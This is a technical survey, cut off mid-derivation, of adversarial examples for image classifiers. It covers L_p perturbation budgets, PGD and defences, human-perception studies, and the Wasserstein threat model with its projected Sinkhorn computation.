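# Wasserstein, perceptual and psychoacoustic adversarial examples as alternatives to L_p perturbations

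## Adversarial examples, L_p budgets and where they part from perception

An adversarial example is an input altered so that a machine-learning model errs on it while a person notices little or no change. For example, a classifier, which assigns each input to one class from a fixed list, correctly labels a photograph of a horse. An attacker then slightly changes the pixel values so that the classifier labels it "truck", though a person still sees a horse. Speech recognisers have the same weakness, with audio samples in place of pixels.

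"Little or nothing" is too vague to compute with, so researchers put a distance in its place. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, write the standard definition as three conditions on a model $F$, an input $x$ of class $c$ and an altered input $\hat{x}$:

$$F(x)=c,\qquad F(\hat{x})\neq c,\qquad D(x,\hat{x})\le\epsilon$$

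An adversarial example is an altered input that the model gets wrong, although it gets the original right, and whose distance $D$ from the original is at most a budget $\epsilon$. Together, $D$ and $\epsilon$ define the threat model, the set of changes an attacker may make. Papers usually also state what the attacker knows. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, assume complete access to the network's structure and parameters, as does much later work.

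### Sizing a change entry by entry

Most research takes $D$ from one family, the L_p norms. An image is a list of numbers, three per pixel if it is in colour, and so is the change $v=\hat{x}-x$. The L_p norm of the change is

$$\|v\|_p=\Big(\sum_i |v_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

Suppose the pixels of a four-pixel greyscale image, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), change by +0.1, −0.2, 0 and +0.2. L_0, which is a count rather than a true norm, is 3 because three pixels changed. L_1, the sum of the absolute changes, is 0.5. L_2, the Euclidean length, is √(0.01 + 0.04 + 0.04) = 0.3. L_infinity, the largest absolute change, is 0.2.

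If one pixel instead changes by 0.5 and the other three stay the same, L_1 is still 0.5, but L_2 and L_infinity both rise to 0.5. An L_1 budget therefore allows either a few conspicuous dots or a faint change spread across many pixels. One strong L_1 attack depended little on such dots in *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026), where capping the largest single change at 4/255 lowered its success rate only from 89.43% to 85.51%.

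Fractions like 4/255 arise because computers store images with 256 brightness levels per entry. An L_infinity budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change every entry by up to eight levels. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), a benchmark of how well AI systems break published defences, uses values it calls standard: 8/255 for CIFAR-10 (colour thumbnails of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 classes), and 0.3 for MNIST (handwritten digits). Many ImageNet results use 4/255 instead.

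### How an attack finds the change

The workhorse is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from the original image plus a small random change within the budget. It then computes the gradient of the model's loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse, with respect to every pixel. The sign of each entry in that gradient gives the direction, brighter or darker, that raises the loss. PGD moves every pixel a fixed small amount $\alpha$ in its own direction. Some pixels may now lie outside the budget, so PGD replaces the image with the nearest allowed one, a step known as projection, and goes round again. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write one round as

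$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y))\big)$$

where $S$ is the set of allowed changes, $\Pi$ the projection, $\theta$ the model's parameters and $y$ the correct label. Under L_infinity the projection is trivial. If a pixel started at level 100 and the budget is 8 levels, anything above 108 becomes 108 and anything below 92 becomes 92. Under L_2 it is hardly harder: if the change is too long, shrink the whole of it to the permitted length.

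Nobody can be sure in general that PGD finds the worst allowed change, because the loss has many local peaks. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better, but conceded that isolated higher peaks might exist. Evaluations today often use AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that includes refined versions of PGD.

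A different approach drops the hard limit and puts the size of the change into the quantity being minimised. Carlini and Wagner trace it to Szegedy and colleagues, who first reported adversarial examples in image classifiers and who minimised

$$c\cdot\|x-x'\|_2^2+\mathrm{loss}(x')$$

over images $x'$ with valid pixel values. The loss here is low when the model gives the answer the attacker wants. The constant $c$ sets the exchange rate between a small change and a successful one, and since no one knows the right rate in advance, the attack solves the problem repeatedly for different values of $c$ and keeps the smallest change that works. Carlini and Wagner built stronger attacks on this penalty principle for L_0, L_2 and L_infinity. They aimed them at defensive distillation, a training method that had cut the success of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, and succeeded on every image.

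PGD searches for a successful attack within a fixed budget, whereas the penalty form searches for the smallest budget at which an attack succeeds. The penalty form also never projects, so it works with any distance that has a usable gradient, which matters a good deal when $D$ is more complicated than an L_p norm.

### Three kinds of defence

Adversarial training puts attacked inputs into the training data. Mądry and colleagues state it as a minimisation wrapped around a maximisation: choose the parameters that make the loss small on the worst allowed change to each training image,

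$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

with PGD standing in for the inner maximum. The gain is real and so is the price. In experiments by Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, an ordinary ResNet-18 network classified 91.67% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly and none at all under attack at 8/255. The same network after adversarial training managed 74.39% and 28.40%. The second figure in each pair is the adversarial accuracy, the share of test inputs the model still classifies correctly under a given attack and budget.

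A certified defence comes with a proof, for each input, that no change within a stated radius alters the output. Carlini and Wagner distinguish attacks, which give an upper bound on robustness, from proofs, which give a lower bound. A better attack may lower the upper bound, as happened with defensive distillation, but no attack within the same threat model can undercut the lower bound. Proofs are much harder to obtain for large networks.

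Randomised smoothing obtains certificates statistically. The defender adds random noise to many copies of the input, classifies each copy and returns the majority answer. A small change to the input barely shifts the distribution of noisy copies, so it cannot overturn a large majority. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) uses Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ and shows that a majority share of at least $p$ certifies an L_2 radius of $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For $\sigma=0.25$ and $p=0.9$, the radius is about 0.32. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) generalises this to other noise distributions. Its guarantees combine a distance between noise distributions with a rule that turns the vote share into a permitted distance, so threat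 models other than L_2 can have certificates too.

### Changes the budget leaves out

Any flaw in $D$ affects everything built on it. Sharif and colleagues say that closeness under $D$ should be both necessary and sufficient for two images to look alike, but L_p norms meet neither condition.

Two images can look alike without being close in L_p distance, because a small shift or rotation can change many pixel values by a large amount. If a black area meets a white one along a vertical edge, sliding the image sideways by one pixel flips every pixel along the edge from 0 to 1. The L_infinity distance is then at its maximum, though hardly anyone would notice the slide. Sharif and colleagues measured two slightly rotated and shifted CIFAR-10 images that fooled a network. At least 3,010 of the 3,072 entries had changed, the L_2 distance was at least 15.83 out of a possible 55.43, and the L_infinity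 distance was at least 0.87 out of 1. These values are far above the usual budgets, and defences built for L_p budgets fail against such transformations.

L_p norms don't depend on where pixels are, so moving brightness to a neighbouring pixel counts as much as moving it across the picture. The Wasserstein distance takes into account how far the brightness moves. *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses* (2020) reports measurements in which the Wasserstein distance grows roughly in line with the magnitude of common real-world changes, while L_2 does not.

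### Changes the budget lets in

To test whether a small L_p distance is sufficient for perceptual similarity, Sharif and colleagues ran an online study for each of L_0, L_2 and L_infinity. They reasoned that asking people directly how similar two images are is unreliable, because images can be similar in many ways. Instead, they showed separate groups different versions of the same images and asked everyone to choose the right label out of ten. If people label the altered images differently from the originals, the two cannot be perceptually alike. One group saw unaltered images, another saw adversarial examples made to fool a network but not people, and the third saw images at a comparable distance from the originals, made to fool both. The attacks targeted adversarially trained networks that Mądry and colleagues had published.

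For L_0, a member of the team edited MNIST digits by hand in a photo editor while watching the network's output. For L_2 and L_infinity, an algorithm steered the perturbation towards high or low structural similarity (SSIM), a score of how alike two images look. The last three columns give the participants' average accuracy.

| Norm | Images | Size of the change | Unaltered | Made to fool the model only | Made to fool people too |
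|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L_0 | 75 MNIST digits | 4.9% of pixels (model only), 4.5% (people too), on average | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L_2 | 100 CIFAR-10 images | 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L_infinity | 100 CIFAR-10 images | 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The workshop abstract by Sharif and colleagues reports 299 participants. A later version of the paper reports 399, with 201 in the L_0 study and 99 in each of the other studies.

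The L_0 result is the starkest and perhaps the least surprising, because 4.5% of a 784-pixel digit is about 35 pixels, enough for a pen stroke. If a stroke turns a 3 into an 8, a person would not consider the model's label of "8" a mistake. The changes in the last two columns are about the same size, so no L_0 budget of that size could allow one set and exclude the other.

The other two results depend more on the thresholds. The L_0 and L_infinity sizes follow earlier work, but Sharif and colleagues found no published L_2 limit for imperceptibility and chose 6 by trial. That limit is generous, since a change that uses the full 8/255 on every entry of a CIFAR-10 image has an L_2 length of only 1.74. The L_infinity limit of 0.1 is about 25/255, three times what is now standard, and even the images meant to fool only the model lowered participants' accuracy by 12 points. Sharif and colleagues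 acknowledge that lower thresholds might not mislead people. The study therefore shows that the norms can fail in this way, but not whether they do at the budgets researchers now use.

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) studied robustness at L_infinity 8/255 on CIFAR-10. The team adversarially trained many networks, varying model size, data size and data quality, and fitted curves that predict how robustness grows with scale. The curves flatten near 90% adversarial accuracy, regardless of compute. To find out why, three team members and GPT-4 labelled the 2,629 test images (out of 10,000) on which AutoAttack had beaten the team's best model. On average, people did 25% worse on the attacked images than on the clean versions. The team judged 727 of the images invalid, meaning that fewer than two of the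 four labellers had named the original class and no person had named it with high confidence. In 39% of those, most of the people made the same wrong choice as the model, because the attack had made the image look like a different class to them too.

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate human accuracy at 90.46%, assuming that people would classify the remaining 7,371 images correctly. The scaling curves flatten at almost exactly that level. The agreement is suggestive but weak evidence, because only three people, all from the research team, labelled the images, and the assumption about the rest can only raise the estimate. The count of invalid images seems more reliable, and it means that a benchmark at this budget penalises models for agreeing with people.

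Whether an L_p perturbation changes what people see depends partly on the model it was computed against. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, showed people larger images for a fifth of a second each and asked them to choose one of nine categories. Within an L_2 budget of 30, changes computed against an ordinary network hardly affected the answers. Changes of the same size computed against an adversarially trained network altered about 90% of the answers, and could steer people to a chosen wrong category 60% of the time, against a chance rate of 11%. A budget of 30 is large even for these images, since changing every entry by 8/255 would give an L_2 distance of about 12 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. But the budget was the same for both networks, so its size alone doesn't explain the difference between them. To fool a more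 robust model, an attacker has to alter things that people also rely on, so as defences improve, L_p attacks at a fixed budget will more often produce images whose labels no longer fit. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports the same effect from informal observation of attacks at 8/255.

Models that are robust to L_p perturbations can still categorise images differently from people. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) built 1,008 images, each of which led two robust ImageNet classifiers to confident but different answers, and asked 60 participants which of the two answers was right. The four classifiers used to make the images matched individual participants' choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while the majority of other participants predicted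 those choices about 86% of the time. Exactly one model in each pair agrees with any given choice, so the average for the four had to be near 50%, and these figures show only that no model stood out. A better test used 17 other robust models that were not involved in making the images. They agreed with participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

### Whether people notice at all

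Most adversarial examples are only supposed to go unnoticed, which is easier than changing what someone sees. Several recent studies test directly whether people notice the tampering.

Redgrave and Czajka asked 330 online participants whether photographs of birds had been altered. Each participant saw ten birds, both clean and attacked at 1, 2, 4 and 8/255. People nearly always missed the smallest changes, but a majority noticed them at 4/255 and more than 80% did at 8/255. Detection rates were lower for faces. In *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025), volunteers trying to pick out the altered photograph did no better than chance at 4/255, but were right 60.8% of the time at 8/255 and 88.3% at 16/255. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), participants flagged only 27.4% of attacked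 images at 8/255 and 42% at 16/255. In *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026), six election-security experts chose 16/255 by majority vote as an imperceptible level for physical examples.

A perturbation of 16/255 is thus plainly visible on a face but goes unremarked on election material. Some of the variation comes from the task, since participants who see the same bird five times can compare the images easily, and a panel vote doesn't test detection. Some comes from the attack, too. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* also compared four attacks at the same budget of 16 by asking ten people to pick the 20 most altered images out of 40. They picked 84% of the images from one attack and about 30% of those from each of two others. An L_infinity budget limits how much each pixel can change,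 but not whether the changes form blotches or fine grain.

Some researchers no longer claim that their perturbations are invisible. The 2025 paper on *RAID*, a dataset for testing detectors of AI-generated images, declines to call its changes of 8/255, 16/255 or 32/255 imperceptible. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) describes an attack at 8/255 as small but sometimes visible on close inspection. That attack changed images about as much as cropping two pixels and resizing, as measured by LPIPS, a distance computed from a neural network's internal activations.

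### The case for L_p, and what a replacement needs

The researchers who set the L_p convention acknowledged its limits. Carlini and Wagner wrote that no distance metric perfectly measures similarity as humans perceive it, and they left the search for a better one to others. Mądry and colleagues adopted the L_infinity limit as a natural notion that earlier work had already studied, but called richer notions of similarity an important direction for future research. They regarded robustness against a well-defined class of attacks as a step towards fully resistant models.

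Projection onto an L_p budget takes one line of code, which makes PGD fast enough to run inside training. Robustness certificates also exist for L_p budgets. A shared budget lets researchers rank defences. Bartoldson and colleagues could report a gain of about three percentage points over the previous best because the public leaderboard RobustBench tests every defence with the same attack at 8/255. They propose keeping that benchmark but deleting the invalid images, which raises their model's score from 73.71% to 79.49% and their estimate of the human score from 90.46% to 96.46%.

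The perceptual objection is much weaker at small budgets. On the bird dataset that Redgrave and Czajka used, an ordinary ResNet-50 fell from 73.72% accuracy to 0.15% at a budget of 1/255. People almost never noticed the change, so this counts as a failure under any definition. The mismatch with perception grows with the budget, and no L_p budget covers the one-pixel shift.

A replacement for L_p distance has to allow changes people overlook and exclude changes they see. A metric designed with human vision in mind may not do this. Using SSIM, one such metric, Sharif and colleagues measured a similarity of 0.36 out of 1 between a picture of a horse and its slightly rotated copy, but 0.89 between two pictures of different animals.

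A replacement for the L_p budget also has to be computable inside an attack. The penalty form needs a gradient and PGD needs a projection, and either must be fast enough for many steps per image. *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations* (2019) gives an iterative algorithm for the Wasserstein projection, so every step of the attack contains a second optimisation. For audio, a limit based on masking, where one sound makes another inaudible, has to be recomputed for each recording because the sounds already in the recording determine what a listener can't hear.

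Last, a defence has to be able to use the new distance. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 commonly runs ten PGD steps on every training image. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that this makes each training iteration take nine times as much computation as an ordinary one, and a slower projection would increase that further. A certified defence also requires a proof that covers every change the new distance allows, including those no attack has found.

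## The Wasserstein distance as a limit on image changes

If an image is pictured as sand heaped on the pixel grid, with tall piles on bright pixels and none on black ones, turning it into another image means moving sand between pixels. The work for each load is its weight times the distance it travels, and the Wasserstein distance between the two images is the least total work needed. Many papers call it the earth mover's distance. It was used on images long before the study of adversarial examples began. *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses* credits a 1989 paper by Peleg, Werman and Rom with proposing it as a measure closer to perception. Thirty years later, *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations* turned it into a threat model.

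### The definition

First divide every pixel value by the sum of them all, so that the image becomes a list of shares adding up to 1. Let $x$ be the original in this form and $z$ the altered image. A transport plan $\Pi$ is a table whose entry $\Pi_{ij}$ gives the mass (the share of brightness) that moves from pixel $i$ to pixel $j$. Mass that stays put sits on the diagonal. If moving one unit of mass from $i$ to $j$ costs $C_{ij}$, the distance is

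$$d_W(x,z)=\min_{\Pi\ge 0}\sum_{i,j}\Pi_{ij}C_{ij}\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_j\Pi_{ij}=x_i,\quad\sum_i\Pi_{ij}=z_j$$

Row $i$ of the table must sum to the mass of pixel $i$ in the original image, and column $j$ to the mass of pixel $j$ in the altered image, so no mass is created or lost. The transport cost is usually the Euclidean distance between the two pixels, which is 1 for a step sideways, 1.41 for a diagonal step and 0 for staying put. Some versions raise the distance to a power $p$ to penalize long moves more heavily, but the main experiments on images use $p=1$.

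Because the shares add up to 1, the distance is the average number of pixels that a unit of brightness travels. A radius of 0.1 therefore lets an attacker move 10% of the brightness by one pixel, 5% by two pixels, or 1% by ten, while the rest stays in place.

### Six pixels, two changes

*Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations* introduces the idea with a single row of six pixels. The left half is white and the right half is black, so the pixels' shares of the total brightness are (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0, 0, 0). One change shifts the row one pixel to the right. The other spreads the same brightness evenly, turning every pixel grey.

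| | Shifted one pixel right | Spread evenly |
|---|---|---|
| Altered row | (0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0, 0) | (1/6, 1/6, 1/6, 1/6, 1/6, 1/6) |
| L_infinity | 0.333 | 0.167 |
| L_2 | 0.471 | 0.408 |
| L_1 | 0.667 | 1 |
| Wasserstein | 1 | 1.5 |

The shift changes only the first pixel, which loses 1/3, and the fourth, which gains 1/3. L_infinity is therefore 1/3 and L_2 is √(1/9 + 1/9) = 0.471. The Wasserstein distance is 1, the smallest possible total of mass times distance moved. Moving each third of the mass one pixel to the right gives 3 × 1/3 × 1 = 1, and moving the first pixel's third three pixels, past the other two, also gives 1/3 × 3 = 1. No plan can give a smaller total, because the mass to the left of each of the first three boundaries between pixels falls by a third, so a third has to cross each of them.

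Spreading the brightness changes all six pixels by 1/6, so the L_infinity distance is 1/6 and the L_2 distance is √(6/36) ≈ 0.408. Half of each white pixel's mass, a sixth of the total, moves three places to the right, so the Wasserstein distance is 3 × 1/6 × 3 = 1.5. Adding up the mass that crosses each boundary between pixels gives the same answer, 1/6 + 2/6 + 3/6 + 2/6 + 1/6 = 1.5.

The shift is thus the larger change under L_infinity and L_2, and the smaller one under the Wasserstein distance. It is also smaller under L_1, and it is smaller under L_0 because it alters two pixels while the spread alters six. The shift is larger under L_2 only because the row is so short. With eight pixels, half of them white, the two L_2 distances are equal at 0.354, and on longer rows the spread is larger under L_2 too. Under L_infinity, the shift is larger at any length. The gap between the two Wasserstein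 distances grows with the length of the row. On 32 pixels, the distance is still 1 for the shift but 8 for the spread.

### Dimming and clipping

The first definition divides each image by its total pixel value, which discards overall brightness, so an image and a much darker copy of it are at distance zero. *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses* describes an attack that only darkens images. It divides every MNIST image by 30, which turns pure white into a level of about 8 out of 255. This caused errors on 86% of the test set in a model that the earlier project had trained to resist Wasserstein attacks. The flaw was more in the stated threat model than in the attacks that people had run, because the original algorithm rescaled its output to the brightness of the input.

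The second defect did affect the attacks. Pixel values have to stay between 0 and 1, and an attack that moves mass onto a bright pixel can push it above 1. L_p attacks handle this by clipping any value above 1 down to 1. This is safe under an L_p budget because the original pixel was in the valid range, so clipping can only bring the altered pixel closer to it. But clipping also removes mass from the image, which is a problem under a Wasserstein budget.

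For example, a row of three pixels holds 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, a total of 2. Moving 0.2 from the third pixel to the second gives (0.9, 1.1, 0), at a Wasserstein distance of 0.2/2 = 0.1 from the original. Clipping turns this into (0.9, 1, 0), with a total of 1.9. Dividing by the new total raises the first pixel's share from 0.45 to 0.474, as if mass had also moved there. The distance from the original is now 0.124, which is 24% over a limit of 0.1 that the image met exactly before clipping.

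The original attack often used less than half of its budget, so it seldom exceeded the limit in this way. Stronger attacks come close to the limit, and when they use the original projection, clipping puts images over budget by 50% on average and by more than 200% in some cases. Wu, Wang and Yu (2020), in *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks*, describe the same problem differently. They don't normalise the images, so their distance is defined only between images of equal total mass, and a clipped image has no Wasserstein distance from its original.

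The corrected definition in *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses* adds two conditions to the distance limit:

$$\mathcal{B}(x,\epsilon)=\{x' : W(x,x')\le\epsilon,\ \ \|x'\|_1=\|x\|_1,\ \ 0\le x'\le 1\}$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are images with pixel values from 0 to 1, and $W$ normalises them before comparing them. The altered image must have the same total brightness as the original, and its pixel values must stay between 0 and 1 without clipping. An attack must therefore project onto the set of images that meet both of these conditions and the Wasserstein limit. Wu and colleagues set the budget as a fraction $\epsilon$ of the image's total mass, which is equivalent for greyscale images.

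The corrected definition leaves a small gap for colour images. It normalises red, green and blue separately and adds the three distances, but its brightness condition, read literally, covers only the total over all three channels. Dimming the red channel and brightening the blue one by the same amount would meet that condition and have a distance of zero. Requiring each channel to keep its total mass would close the gap, and an attack that only moves mass within channels already meets this requirement.

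### The cost of slides, rotations and blurs

The Wasserstein distance is appealing largely because L_p norms overstate the size of some ordinary image changes, such as translations and blurs. The same paper measured some of these changes, averaging over each dataset's full test set. Translations are given as a percentage of the image's width, and blurs by kernel width, which is the size in pixels of the patch over which the blur averages.

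| Change | MNIST L_2 | MNIST Wasserstein | CIFAR-10 L_2 | CIFAR-10 Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation 5% | 5.2 | 1.0 | 41.0 | 1.0 |
| Translation 10% | 8.1 | 2.2 | 61.6 | 2.0 |
| Translation 20% | 10.3 | 4.2 | 82.6 | 3.7 |
| Rotation 5° | 3.7 | 0.5 | 38.4 | 0.8 |
| Rotation 10° | 5.4 | 0.8 | 54.8 | 1.6 |
| Rotation 20° | 7.8 | 1.5 | 71.4 | 2.8 |
| Blur 3 | 3.2 | 0.3 | 14.8 | 0.8 |
| Blur 5 | 5.5 | 1.0 | 25.4 | 1.6 |
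| Blur 7 | 6.5 | 1.6 | 31.3 | 2.2 |

The two distances have different units, so only their growth is comparable. The L_2 scale for CIFAR-10 is unusual because several entries exceed 55.43, the largest L_2 distance possible between two such images with pixel values from 0 to 1. The CIFAR-10 Wasserstein figures look like averages over the colour channels, because the formula as printed would give a distance of 3 for shifting a colour image by one pixel.

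When the translation quadruples, the Wasserstein distance grows by a factor of 4.2 on MNIST and 3.7 on CIFAR-10, while L_2 only doubles. For rotation, the factors are 3.0 and 3.5, compared with about 2 for L_2. Blur fits this pattern less well. On MNIST, the Wasserstein distance grows more than fivefold as the kernel widens from three pixels to seven.

Proportional growth is a sensible property for a distance, but every change in the table exceeds the radii that two papers use on CIFAR-10. *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations* uses a radius of 0.1 for its main result on that dataset, and Wu and colleagues test radii from 0.001 to 0.005. Sliding a whole image by one pixel moves all of its mass by one pixel, so the distance is 1. These radii therefore exclude the one-pixel slide, just as L_p norms are often criticized for doing. A radius of 1 would allow the slide,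 but it would also allow every other rearrangement in which brightness travels one pixel on average, including many that would ruin the image.

### Short moves within one colour

A transport plan has an entry for every pair of pixels. For an ImageNet photograph of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, the plan has more than 22 billion entries, too many to fit in the memory of most graphics processors. *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations* and Wu et al. therefore both use local plans, in which mass can move only within the 5-by-5 block centred on its pixel, so each pixel has 25 possible destinations.

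Every image that a local plan produces is still valid under the full threat model, so the restriction can only make an attack weaker. It rules out all translations of more than two pixels, whatever the radius. It also rules out most large rotations, since rotating a CIFAR-10 image by 20° moves the midpoint of each edge by more than five pixels. The restriction seems to matter little for fooling a classifier. In the 2019 experiments, 7-by-7 plans did about as well as 5-by-5 plans, and 3-by-3 plans had difficulty only on MNIST, where they could not reduce accuracy below 41% against a model built to withstand L_infinity attacks.

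Both attacks also prevent mass from moving between colour channels. Red brightness can move to another pixel but can't become green, so no budget lets an attacker turn a red car green or give a whole photograph a warmer tint. Colours can still change locally, because the three channels can move independently. If a grey pixel's red moves left and its blue moves right, the pixel turns green and its neighbours take on a tint.

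The condition on total mass excludes some changes that people cannot see. Raising every pixel by one level out of 255, for example, adds mass and is therefore outside the threat model at every radius.

### Whether the distance tracks perception

*Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations* presents the Wasserstein distance as capturing the kinds of change a classifier ought to ignore, but a simple calculation gives reason to doubt this. In a plain mid-grey image of 32 by 32 pixels, each pixel holds 1/1,024 of the mass. Moving all of one pixel's brightness to its neighbour therefore adds about 0.001 to the distance and leaves a black dot beside a white one. A radius of 0.1 allows 102 such pairs, and even 0.005 allows five. Each affected pixel changes by half the brightness range, about sixteen times the usual L_infinity budget of 8/255, and the dots would be obvious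 on a plain background. The paper does point out that a small budget can empty a pixel, but it presents this as an obstacle to certified defences, because methods that track the range of values each pixel can take are uninformative if that range runs from minimum to maximum.

The distance also treats black and white differently in a way that people don't. If a white digit covers a tenth of a black picture, shifting the digit by one pixel gives a distance of 1. If the picture is inverted, so that the digit is black on white, the same shift moves the same amount of brightness in the opposite direction. But the picture now holds nine times as much brightness in total, so the distance falls to 0.11, even though a viewer would see the digit make the same small movement.

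The 2019 attack's perturbations followed the shapes in the image, whereas L_infinity perturbations also covered the background, and this was taken as evidence in the distance's favour. Some of that follows from the definition, at least on MNIST, where a black background has no mass to move and a local plan can't carry ink far from the strokes. But Wu and colleagues trace the effect mainly to the algorithm. To make the projection fast, the original attack added an entropy term, which smooths the transport plan by favouring many small moves. Their own attacks moved only a few pixels and lost the shapes when they used little or no smoothing, but the shapes returned when they increased it. Perturbations therefore look less like natural distortions when an attack solves the stated problem more accurately.

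No published study seems to have tested whether people notice changes made to images under a Wasserstein budget. In the closest study, *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) showed participants photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat. Participants pressed an arrow key to gradually strengthen a change and stopped when they could just see it. The ten types of change ranged from altering a single colour value in one pixel to altering the whole picture. Sen and colleagues recruited 68 people and kept the 42 who passed all the attention checks.

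A distance that matched perception would have about the same value at the point where people noticed a change, whatever the type of change. But on the cat photograph, the earth mover's distance was far larger when people noticed a change to every pixel than when they noticed one confined to a central rectangle of 8 by 12 pixels, and the difference was far too large to be due to chance. Of the measures Sen and colleagues tried, the L_3 norm of the pixel changes varied least.

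This is only weak evidence against the Wasserstein distance. The formula printed by Sen and colleagues moves mass along a single line of numbers, with cost $|a-b|$, rather than between positions on a two-dimensional grid, so it may not be the distance that the attacks use. Also, none of the ten changes came from a Wasserstein attack. They altered values in place, the kind of change that L_p norms describe best. A fair test would also need to include small shifts and distortions.

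*A new Image Similarity Metric* (Di Marino, Bevilacqua and colleagues, 2026) uses the earth mover's distance to compare textures, rather than to measure how much raw brightness moves. It adds a separate term for colour differences, computed in a colour space designed around human vision.

### Moving data instead of brightness

"Wasserstein" in the title of a robustness paper often refers to something else. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, also limit an adversary by Wasserstein distance, but the mass in question is probability, and it moves between whole data points. Their starting point is the distribution $P_0$ from which the training examples come. The adversary may replace it with any distribution $P$ within a radius $\rho$, and the defender looks for the model parameters $\theta$ that do best against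 the worst such replacement:

$$\min_\theta\ \sup_{P:\,W_c(P,P_0)\le\rho}\ \mathbb{E}_{P}\big[\ell(\theta;Z)\big]$$

where $\ell$ is the loss and $Z$ a data point. The cost $c$ of turning one data point into another is typically the square of an ordinary L_p distance between them. Sliding an image by one pixel is therefore as expensive as it always was under L_p, because nothing in this set-up takes account of where pixels are.

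Another difference is that the radius limits the average cost over the whole dataset, not the cost for each image. Suppose there are 100 images, the cost is the squared L_2 distance and the radius $\rho$ is 1. The adversary could change every image by an L_2 distance of 1, or leave 99 alone and change the last by a distance of 10. A per-image limit of 1 would forbid the second option.

Since the problem is intractable for deep networks at an arbitrary radius, Sinha and colleagues replace the limit with a penalty. For each training example $z_0$ the adversary looks for the $z$ that maximises

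$$\ell(\theta;z)-\gamma\,c(z,z_0)$$

With a smooth loss and a large enough $\gamma$, this expression has a single peak, which gradient ascent can find reliably. Finding it gives an upper bound on the worst-case average loss. However, a high $\gamma$ limits the method to small or moderate changes. *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (2026), from the same line of work, notes that a large penalty keeps the altered examples so close to the originals that the adversarial risk approaches the ordinary training loss.

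*Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025) lets an adversary split the probability of one data point among several altered versions of it and choose the weights for all the points jointly, which has no counterpart in an attack on a single image. Such an attack tests a model's average performance on shifted data, so its radius is not comparable with one that measures brightness moved across a pixel grid.

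## How Wasserstein attacks are computed and how strong they are

PGD carries over to a Wasserstein budget with one difference. After each gradient step, the attack has to replace the image with the nearest one that moving brightness can reach at a cost of at most $\epsilon$. Even checking whether an image is within budget means solving an optimisation problem, since the distance is itself a minimum over transport plans. The projection has to choose an image and a plan together:

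$$\min_{z,\ \Pi\ge 0}\ \tfrac12\|w-z\|_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_j\Pi_{ij}=x_i,\quad\sum_i\Pi_{ij}=z_j,\quad\sum_{i,j}\Pi_{ij}C_{ij}\le\epsilon$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $w$ the image after the gradient step and $z$ the projected image. The plan $\Pi$ has an entry for every pair of pixels, so the number of unknowns grows with the square of the number of pixels. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, so its plan has 614,656 entries. The plan for a CIFAR-10 image has just over a million for each colour channel. A general-purpose solver can handle one such problem, but an attack has to project after every step and may take hundreds of steps on each test image.

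### Projected Sinkhorn

*Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations* gets round this by solving a slightly different problem. It keeps the constraints and adds an entropy term to the objective:

$$\min_{z,\ \Pi\ge 0}\ \tfrac12\|w-z\|_2^2+\frac1\lambda\sum_{i,j}\Pi_{ij}\log\Pi_{ij}$$

The new sum is lower for plans that spread each pixel's mass over many destinations. The larger the constant $\lambda$, the less this spreading affects the sum. The main experiments set $\lambda$ to 1,000 for MNIST and 3,000 for CIFAR-10. Cuturi used the same technique in 2013 to approximate the Wasserstein distance itself, with a procedure called Sinkhorn iteration.

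The benefit is that every entry of the best plan now has a fixed form:

$$\Pi_{ij}=e^{\alpha_i}\,e^{-\psi C_{ij}-1}\,e^{\beta_j}$$

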